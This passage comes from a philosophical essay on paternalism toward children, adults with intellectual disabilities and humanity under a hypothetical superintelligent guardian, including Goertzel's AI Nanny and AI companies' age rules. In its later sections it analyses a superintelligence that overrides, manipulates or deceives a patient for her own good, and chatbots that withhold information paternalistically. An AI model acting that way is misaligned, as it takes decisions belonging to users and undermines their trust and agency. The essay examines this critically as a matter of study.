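Franklin-Hall accepts that the line between childhood and adulthood is largely conventional. A society may set the age of majority wherever it best helps young people enter the adult world, and may reasonably set it later if its economy needs highly educated workers. He adds that the limited freedom of adolescence is part of a "life script" that people in our culture use to make sense of their lives.

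A critic will say that this only restates the custom that needs defending. Societies that kept women under the authority of fathers and husbands also had a script for a woman's life, and many women used it to make sense of theirs. The custom also isn't applied evenly to children. *Disabling Intervention* (McDonough and Taylor 2021) draws on research showing that American schools often treat Black children as older than they are when punishing them, while also restricting them more than other children.

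Franklin-Hall has a good reply about women: their subjection never ended, and it kept them out of the roles from which people build a life. It therefore violates his conditions, however familiar it may be. On this reading, custom only determines how long the preparation lasts, and the conditions justify the paternalism.

But custom can affect whether people meet the conditions. Cave and Cave's *Skeleton Keys to Hospital Doors* discusses evidence that adolescence can continue into the mid-twenties and considers whether the law on refusing medical treatment should take account of it. Suppose a society went further and raised the age of majority to 25, barring younger people from marrying, signing leases or entering a profession. Its 24-year-olds would have few adult roles for paternalism to interrupt, because the law had kept them out. Franklin-Hall says that adolescents lack a definite sense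 of who they are partly because nobody expects them to take on adult roles yet. He insists that people have enough time left to make a life, which limits how long a society can extend this period. That rules out an age of majority of 60, but it is less clear that it rules out 25.

### If the child never grew up

Suppose a girl stops developing, in mind and body, at 12 and lives another 70 years. Which of her parents' powers would her guardians still have when she was 60?

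If a girl were never going to outgrow childhood, the argument from incompetence would still let her guardians override her wherever she couldn't choose well, because it rests only on what she can't do now. The argument from the lack of a settled will would also still apply if she lacked one. But Schapiro also requires guardians to help a child out of that condition, and this girl's guardians could no longer say that their authority was helping her to outgrow it.

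Defenders of interest protection would still care as much about the girl's health and safety, but she would have no later autonomy to protect. They would have less reason to make her do hours of homework she disliked, and should give more weight to her present liberty and enjoyment. On the caretaker thesis, she would never become an adult who could approve of what her guardians had done. They could still ask what she would choose if she were a competent adult, but they would be governing her by the wishes of someone she was never going to be. The stage-of-life argument would fail completely, because her preparation would never end and there would be nothing to prepare her for.

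Now suppose she understands medical decisions as well as the physician's 12-year-old does, and already cares about things in a stable way. The arguments from incompetence and from the lack of a settled will don't apply to those decisions, and it is hard to see what would justify another 70 years of other people choosing her bedtime, her friends and her religion. Much of parents' authority over older children seems acceptable only because it ends. Someone would have to keep making most decisions for a three-year-old who stopped developing, because she would still need it.

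### Adults with lasting intellectual disabilities

Some adults have lifelong intellectual disabilities, and the law has long grouped them with children. Dwyer traces the state's power to act as a parent to seventeenth-century England, where the Court of Chancery took over responsibility for people the law called "infants", "lunatics" and "imbeciles".

Talk of "mental age" strengthens the comparison between adults with intellectual disabilities and children. McDonough and Taylor quote the disability scholar Alison Kafer, who observes that people who think of children as "unfinished" adults often come to see these adults as unfinished too. They argue that most philosophical defences of paternalism in education assume a pupil who will develop the reasoning and independence of a typical adult. A pupil who won't develop them then seems to need supervision for life.

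This expectation affects what schools teach. Preparation for adult life often focuses on arranging guardianship, and schools leave out or limit lessons about sex and citizenship. Such schooling falls well short of Franklin-Hall's conditions because it restricts a pupil throughout her youth without preparing her to take charge of anything. If her lack of preparation then counts as evidence that she needs a guardian, the school has helped create the incapacity that justifies guardianship.

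McDonough and Taylor also object to measuring people against a typical adult. McDonough's son Owen, who is 25 and has an intellectual disability, loves messaging his friends and writes everything in capital letters. His parents tried on and off for years to correct this. Then his uncle suggested capitals might make the words easier for him to tell apart, and Owen does seem to read his own messages aloud more fluently than other people's. A teacher who wanted him to write like other adults could have taken away something that helped him read. McDonough and Taylor still think paternalism can have a place in educating pupils with intellectual disabilities, provided it develops abilities they actually have.

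Franklin-Hall rejects the idea that an adult with the "mental age" of 13 should have the same liberties as an ordinary 13-year-old. The adult is already living the only adult life she will have, and restricting her takes away her control of it, so we should be very reluctant to do it. If she can't live without assistance, he thinks we should design it to let her direct her own life as far as possible. On his view, then, the permanence of her disability counts against treating her like a child.

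The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) takes a similar approach. Article 12 recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires states to give them access to any support they need to exercise it. Under traditional guardianship, a court appoints somebody to decide for a person, usually according to her best interests. Under supported decision-making, she decides for herself, and people she trusts explain the options, help her think them through and make sure others understand her decision.

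Countries disagree about how far Article 12 goes. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace guardianship and other forms of substitute decision-making with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than her best interests. Canada has reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

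A hard case would be a 42-year-old woman with an infected foot and an intellectual disability who, after weeks of patient explanation, still doesn't understand that death is permanent. She refuses an amputation, saying she wants to keep her foot, but she also says she wants to see her sister next summer. Her supporters might reasonably conclude that the operation fits her wishes better than her refusal does. If someone overrides her refusal, the justification is that she can't understand this decision. That justification doesn't depend on her growing up, and it doesn't extend to where she lives or whom she loves. Article 12 also requires any measures affecting her legal capacity to be as short as possible and regularly reviewed.

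The 42-year-old in the test case will also always be less able than the superintelligence. If people who permanently lack ordinary abilities should be helped to make their own decisions before anyone decides for them, it would be strange if she had a weaker claim to that help because she has all those abilities. A superintelligence could explain her options and find out what she wants better than any human supporter, so she would have less need of a substitute decision-maker than almost anyone has now.

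### A guardian that promises to leave

The superintelligence in the test case never has to give up its power, but we can change the case by giving it a fixed term. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something like this for humanity. He worried that people might create a Singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, before they knew how to make it turn out well. His solution was an AI roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and control of a huge robot force. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and hand over control within 200 years.

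Ben Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. But his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for an AI that never goes away and prevents the Singularity forever, as well as one that only delays it. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* says the AI's role could end after a set time, when certain conditions hold, or never.

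Much of what this AI would do isn't paternalism. Stopping somebody from building a weapon that could kill millions, for example, would protect other people, which Mill's liberty principle allows. Goertzel also wants the AI to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, but that wouldn't protect an individual if most people were happy for the AI to override her. It's also unclear what abolishing involuntary death would mean for the woman with the infected foot, who doesn't want to die but has chosen to risk it.

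If the AI could also override individuals for their own good until the 200 years were over, the term would fail Franklin-Hall's conditions in several ways, even though it might look like a long childhood.

At the end of the term, power would pass to a more intelligent AI, not to the people under guardianship. If parents handed their daughter over to stricter and cleverer parents on her 18th birthday, she would not have come of age. Goertzel hopes that people will be free to live in many different ways after the transfer, but says he doesn't know what will happen.

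The end date isn't firm either. If nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, he suggests launching the AI again for another couple of centuries. The end of the guardianship would depend on results, whereas parents' authority ends when the child reaches a set age, whether or not the parents have succeeded. If people solved the problems after only 20 years, they would still have to wait another 180. He replies that nobody would die in the meantime and everyone would have a pretty good time. That might satisfy someone who cares only about her welfare, but not someone who wants to run her own life.

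Goertzel also wants humanity to "grow up" collectively, which applies the comparison with growing up to a species rather than a person. A woman of 42 is already grown up, even if her species has more to learn. Mill made a similar mistake when he described whole peoples as being in their nonage, or legal childhood.

### Adults alive at the start and people born later

A guardianship that starts and ends on the same dates for everyone affects people very differently. The table shows what a 200-year guardianship would mean if people lived to 82 and if nobody had to die.

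| Person | Years under guardianship if she dies at 82 | Age at release if nobody has to die |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 42 when it starts | 40, the rest of her life | 242 |
| Born in year 50 | 82, her whole life | 150 |
| Born in year 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Born in year 182 | 18 | 18 |

With ordinary lifespans, the guardianship is permanent for every adult alive when it begins and for everyone born in the first 118 years. Their descendants' freedom does not compensate them. For a guardianship to resemble childhood, each person would need her own end date that she could expect to live to see.

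If nobody has to die, the 42-year-old will live to see her release. She may even be near the beginning of her life. If she lives to 969, like Methuselah, then at 42 she has lived about the same share of her life as a child of three and a half who will live to 82. But she also has a job, friends and a marriage, and has made plans around them, so Franklin-Hall's condition about adult roles protects her however many centuries she has left. The superintelligence could ask her to accept a fixed term of paternalism, as she might accept a long course of treatment, but her greater life expectancy doesn't entitle it to impose one.

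To avoid interrupting her life, it could try leaving her job and marriage alone and overriding only particular decisions, such as her refusal of the amputation. That would respect much of her global autonomy. But Franklin-Hall holds that minimally competent adults must ordinarily control their particular choices too, because paternalism toward them can no longer be justified as preparation. Forcing the amputation on her wouldn't prepare her for authority over her life, since she already had it.

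At first, people born under the superintelligence's guardianship have no established lives for it to interrupt. Suppose they can expect to live for 969 years and will each be free at 200, and everyone knows this. The stage-of-life argument might seem to permit this, as it might for a race of Methuselahs, but these people would fall in love, make things and form convictions long before 200. To keep them at the beginning of their lives, the superintelligence would have to spend nearly two centuries preventing them from taking on anything that mattered. If it let them take on adult roles, its authority would have to end much sooner.

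A benevolent superintelligence would also have a reason to postpone the end of each person's supervision whenever a little more would do her good. Human parents may feel the same just before a child turns 18, but the law doesn't let them act on it. Franklin-Hall's argument could let a superintelligence restrict a child until 18 on the same terms as her parents, if it is a suitable guardian at all. But for the end date to mean anything, the superintelligence would have to stop on her 18th birthday, even if it could prove that ten more years of its care would give her a better life.

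## Whether the guardian needs to stand in the right relationship

A father may make his ten-year-old finish her homework before she goes out, but a stranger on the bus may not, even though the child is equally immature with either of them. The accounts discussed so far justify paternalism by features of the child, such as her poor judgement or stage of life, so they need a further explanation of why it matters who the guardian is.

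Schroeder starts with the relationship instead. The word "paternalism" comes from the Latin for "father", and he takes this literally. On his view, wrongful paternalism is treating someone as if you were her parent when you aren't. Others should normally leave a competent adult alone because hardly anyone has the relationship to her that parents have to a small child.

### What parents have that strangers lack

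A defender of the other accounts might reply that any adult could override an immature child's choices if society didn't reserve this power for a few guardians, who can delegate it to teachers and coaches. Schroeder doubts that delegation explains all the authority other adults have. Grandparents sometimes offer children rewards against the parents' wishes, and a swimming coach who has earned a girl's trust over many years may press her about more than swimming. Schroeder thinks such people have some authority of their own because their relationships with the child are partly like a parent's.

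He emphasizes that parents influence their child's choices and character, expect to keep doing so far into the future, and are committed to it. He connects these features of parenthood to autonomy. A person is autonomous when her actions come from her own self, and paternalism is objectionable when it interferes with that. But a child's self is still taking shape, partly under her parents' influence, so her parents can act on a prediction about who she will become and help make it come true.

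Schroeder's seven-year-old daughter once asked him to help her write a book. He thinks she would probably have forgotten about it if he hadn't pressed her to find time and let her stay up late to work on it. She came to care about the book so much that she now presses him. He describes this kind of parenting as a bet. His more extreme example is Earl Woods, who introduced his son Tiger to golf before Tiger was two and, according to Schroeder, used coercion to keep him practising. If Tiger is proud of that early work as something of his own, his father may have respected his autonomy after all, though other fathers who do the same will lose the bet.

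This account doesn't need a particular birthday or ability to separate children from adults, because parents' authority shrinks as they have less influence over their child and less time in which to use it. Schroeder can also accept that a child has a voice of her own, which Schapiro denies. His four-year-old son can choose a toy perfectly well, but in a house with thousands of toys he often wants whichever one his sister has. Schroeder may steer him towards another because this particular choice comes from jealousy.

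On the relational account, the physician in the hospital case seems to have no more authority over the 12-year-old's foot than over the 42-year-old's, because he is a stranger to the child. Her parents might have some authority to overrule her.

The bet has the same weakness as later approval, because parents who raise a child in a closed sect may win it too. Schroeder accepts that parents can wrong a child without interfering with her autonomy, for example by teaching her distorted values or grooming her to be happy with a low place in an unequal society. That seems right, but then we need a standard besides the relationship to judge how parents use their influence.

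### Who may override a child, and when

Godwin had already replied to a simpler appeal to parenthood by the philosopher Douglas Husak, who suggested that a parent may control a child's diet partly because parents are especially appropriate people to do it. She argues that parents' special duties can determine at most who should override a child, not when anyone should. Parents may know and love their children better than others do, but she adds that parents' interests can conflict with their children's.

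She also asks why these duties should end when the child grows up. If they didn't, the important difference would be between people who have parents and people who don't, and an orphan of ten would be as free from paternalism as an adult. If they do end, that needs explaining, and the usual explanation is that adults have abilities that children lack. The fact that law and custom give parents such duties for a limited time doesn't show that they ought to.

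Schroeder's paper, published after Godwin's, contains an answer to Godwin's question about timing. A parent's authority lasts as long as the relationship gives him enough influence, and covers the matters over which he has it. But suppose two 16-year-olds are equally sensible. One's father encouraged her to think for herself, while the other's kept her dependent and away from her friends. The second father has more influence over his daughter, so on Schroeder's account he seems to have more authority, though intuitively he should have less.

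It seems better to require both a suitable relationship and a child who needs help. The relationship would explain why a stranger on the bus may not enforce homework, and the need would explain why parents may enforce it when their child is ten but not when the child is thirty. But including the need brings back the dispute about what children lack.

### Whether a superintelligence could have such a relationship

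The superintelligence in the test case has all three of Schroeder's features to a greater degree than any parent. It can influence nearly everything about the woman's life, it expects to do so until she dies, and because it is benevolent, it is committed to her good. It could also win every bet by shaping her to regard the amputation as her own choice, and by Schroeder's standard this would seem to respect her autonomy.

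Schroeder accepts that paternalism between adults is sometimes permissible, but only in lasting, committed relationships, such as those between spouses, siblings or very close friends. He adds that we can still object to a paternalistic state if we hold that a state is not, or should not be, in such a relationship with each of its citizens. The same premise would rule out paternalism by a superintelligence that supervised a whole population, but it is harder to defend there because a superintelligence, unlike a government, could know each person intimately.

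Two features of close relationships between adults might still exclude the superintelligence. Spouses and friends shape each other, but the woman can hardly shape the superintelligence. Spouses and friends also usually chose their relationship and can leave it. Children didn't choose their parents, but they begin life needing somebody to look after them, and a competent adult doesn't. If we require an adult to have accepted the relationship, the woman is protected until she agrees to it. But that protection comes from her authority to agree or refuse, which the relationship was supposed to explain.

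### Whose decision it is

Even a close relationship isn't always enough. If the woman's husband arranged the amputation while she was asleep, most people would think he had wronged her, no matter how committed he was or how well he knew her.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers an explanation, which Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, examines. In her definition, one person treats another paternalistically when she does four things:

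- She aims to affect the other person or the area of life in which that person is entitled to act.
- She puts her own judgement or action in place of the other person's.
- She does so about the other person's interests, or about matters that are legitimately under that person's control.
- She does so because she regards her own judgement or ability as superior in some respect.

Nothing in the definition requires her to be wrong about whose judgement is superior. The objection is that the decision belonged to somebody else.

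Groll develops the idea with two cases about Fatima, who is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs. In the first, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home. This violates her property rights, which might explain why it is wrong. In the second, she would have to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. He still acts only for her good and without caring whether she wants his help. Groll argues that he wrongs her here too, because competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Anyone else needs their authorisation, which can be implicit, as it usually is with presents and surprise parties.

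Groll's right is useful in the test case because a superintelligence might never need to touch the woman. If it ran the hospital, it could refuse to supply antibiotics until she accepted the amputation. It might say that it owned the drugs and that nobody had forced her. On Groll's view, it would still wrong her if its only reason for withholding the drugs was that she would be better off without that choice. Some people will think this view is too strict in the case of Rob, who surely may decide who drives his car, but it is more convincing when the guardian controls everything the person needs.

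In *Identity Threat*, Cholbi distinguishes being better at making a decision from being entitled to make it. In one example, Tina thinks her younger sister Ursula should go to the more demanding of two universities. Ursula may admit that Tina is wiser about education, but she is unlikely to admit that Tina is her moral superior, entitled to direct her choices in matters that mainly concern Ursula.

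Tina could get her way by posting Ursula's application to the other university too late, by exaggerating the nightlife at the university Tina prefers, or by hiding the other one's brochures so that Ursula never seriously considers it. Cholbi thinks each plan is worse than the one before. Posting the application late interferes only with Ursula's ability to get what she has chosen. Exaggerating the nightlife interferes with how she compares her options. Hiding the brochures interferes with what she can consider at all, which is closest to her understanding of what she values.

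If Cholbi is right, a superintelligence that quietly removed antibiotics from the list of treatments would in this respect treat the woman worse than one that openly refused to supply them. Forced surgery is harder to place in his ranking because it also violates her body. But his ranking helps explain why paternalism doesn't become harmless when nobody notices it.

None of this explains the difference between the two patients by itself. Shiffrin doesn't consider it paternalism to treat children as children, and the right Groll describes belongs only to competent people. Groll gives a version of the case in which Fatima is ten and Rob is her father, and finds nothing wrong with Rob keeping her at home. Both accounts therefore still need something like a threshold of competence, which the 12-year-old may meet.

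### When the guardian's low opinion is true

Jonathan Quong thinks paternalists act on a negative judgement about someone's ability to run her own life, and that doing so fails to respect an adult as a free and equal citizen. *The Problem of Paternal Motives* (2013) challenges his attempt to explain this disrespect by appeal to a person's moral status.

One difficulty is that the judgement may be true. Moral equality doesn't require equal ability. A doctor who notices that a patient is bad at estimating risks doesn't deny that her life matters as much as his, and it would be strange if respecting her required him to believe something false. Quong could reply that the doctor may hold the belief but may not take over her decision because of it. The objection would then depend on whose decision it is, as it does for Shiffrin, rather than on the doctor's low opinion of her.

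Quong is especially concerned about guardians who see faults in others that they don't see in themselves. A politician who taxes sugary drinks may have a weakness for them too, and people resent being corrected by someone no better than they are. The superintelligence is better than they are, and has no appetite or fear of surgery to overcome. Losing at chess to a computer is less humiliating than losing to a younger brother, and being overruled by a superintelligence might likewise be less humiliating than being overruled by a neighbour.

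The social effects could also be milder if the superintelligence supervised everyone in the same way, because nobody would have much reason to look down on the woman for being supervised. If it overruled only the people it thought especially foolish, their neighbours might soon learn who they were.

So an adult's complaint that a guardian insults her by setting itself above her is much weaker when the guardian isn't human and is right about her judgement. She can still object just as strongly that the guardian has taken a decision that belongs to her, since Mill's argument about the value of choosing for oneself is likewise unaffected by the existence of a better judge. But for anyone who thinks people have authority over their lives only because it usually serves their interests, equal standing gives her little protection.

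### Proposals for an AI parent

Some people find the relationship between parent and child an attractive model for life with a superintelligence, with humanity as the child. A good parent protects a child from disaster, lets her make small mistakes and withdraws support as she becomes more capable. He also accepts that her values may differ from his, and puts her interests before his own. This model relies partly on people's incompetence, because the AI would make better decisions than they would, and partly on the relationship, because the AI would be committed to helping them become independent.

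It describes how a decent guardian should behave, but doesn't show that adults need one. An AI parent that kept control until the woman matched its own ability would never give it up. If it planned to keep control only until she could manage an ordinary human life, it would have no reason to take control at all, because she can already do that.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed instead that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A mother responds to her baby's crying because she cares about the baby, and a superintelligence that cared about people that way wouldn't want to get rid of them.

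Hinton appeals to the relationship to explain why a superintelligence would let humanity survive, not why it should have authority over anyone. Maternal care alone wouldn't protect the woman from paternalism. A baby can make its mother come but can't refuse a vaccination, and a mother who couldn't bear to lose her child would be especially unlikely to accept a 50% risk of the child's death.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her view is closer to the objection from equal standing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Hinton was offering a simplified version of LeCun's own idea of building AI systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. He suggested submission to humans and empathy as two of the guardrails. Submission and empathy could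 conflict when the woman refuses the operation, and she is safe only if submission takes priority.

### Keeping people's options open

*Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks when the relationship between AI and humans becomes like that between an adult and a child. Its main concern is value lock-in, in which powerful AI systems fix one set of values for a very long time and people can no longer escape them. Even a well-meaning AI might do this by acting on its own interpretation of what is good for people.

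The post therefore explores a different approach, in which an AI helps people without first deciding what is good for them. The AI would increase their "empowerment", a measure of how far a person's choice of action determines what happens later. A person's empowerment is zero if the future will be the same whatever she does, and highest if she can bring about any possible future by choosing the right action. The justification for this help is the value of being able to choose one's way of life, and it doesn't require the AI to have a parental relationship with the people it helps.

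This seems to protect the woman, but it may not. Researchers can measure empowerment in bits, and a reliable choice among 1,024 futures is worth 10 bits because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Suppose she has that many possible futures with both feet and half as many with a prosthesis, and that death is the same outcome whatever she had planned. Her later empowerment is then her chance of survival multiplied by the number of bits:

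antibiotics: 0.50 × 10 = 5 bits

amputation: 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 bits

Before she decides, the AI would leave the decision to her, since she could still choose the amputation. Once she refuses it, an AI that considered only her remaining options would overrule her. The post describes the same problem with autopilots that are built to preserve a pilot's options and may keep hovering when the pilot wants to land. People often want options so that they can eventually give some up, and the post concludes that an AI would probably also have to consider what the person is trying to achieve.

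An AI could also raise someone's empowerment by deceiving her, because the measure depends partly on what she believes she can do. A woman in a locked room who wrongly thinks a lever opens the door counts as more empowered than one who knows it doesn't. The post suggests that an AI would lose her trust if it misled her often, but a superintelligence might lie too well to be caught.

### What AI companies' rules do now

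AI companies already have to decide whom to treat as an adult. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company wants to treat adult users like adults but puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. For example, ChatGPT can help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide but should refuse to help a teenager with one. In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active.

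In the same month, Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants its AI model Claude to think and behave. Under it, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview and care about their long-term well-being. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy.

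| User | OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT | Anthropic's rules for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Broad freedom within safety limits | Usually respect her choice when only she is at risk |
| Under 18 | Extra limits on content such as violent or romantic role play | Age-appropriate answers; Anthropic's own app is for adults only |
| Age uncertain | Teenage settings until she proves her age | Treat her as an adult unless there are signs that she is a minor |

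OpenAI relies mainly on the argument from incompetence for teenagers and appeals to freedom for adults. It cites differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. Those are close to the abilities that Icenogle's team found still developing after 18.

Anthropic's constitution calls various forms of paternalism and moralising disrespectful, which is the objection from equal standing. But it also asks Claude to weigh autonomy against welfare, which is a way of balancing interests. This balancing may work well while an AI knows little about a user's life. A much more capable AI could be confident of larger benefits, and would more often find that welfare outweighed autonomy unless the constitution gave autonomy more weight or made it a fixed limit.

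These rules can be paternalistic, even though they mostly concern what an AI will help with and so may seem too mild to count. A chatbot that withholds information from an adult purely for her own good is in the same position as Rob when he hides his own keys. Its refusal matters more if she can't get the information elsewhere.

The companies' different defaults also lead to different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and age prediction correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It would give the teenage settings to 90 minors and 90 adults, so half the people restricted would be adults. Those adults could remove the restrictions by proving their age. Anthropic's default would restrict fewer adults but probably miss more minors.

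Neither company asks adults to prove that they have good judgement. OpenAI's software estimates age from behaviour, and OpenAI then treats age as a sign of immaturity, although behaviour might reveal immaturity more directly. A 42-year-old who writes to ChatGPT like an impulsive teenager can regain the adult settings by proving her age, but OpenAI offers no test of maturity that would let a prudent 16-year-old use them.
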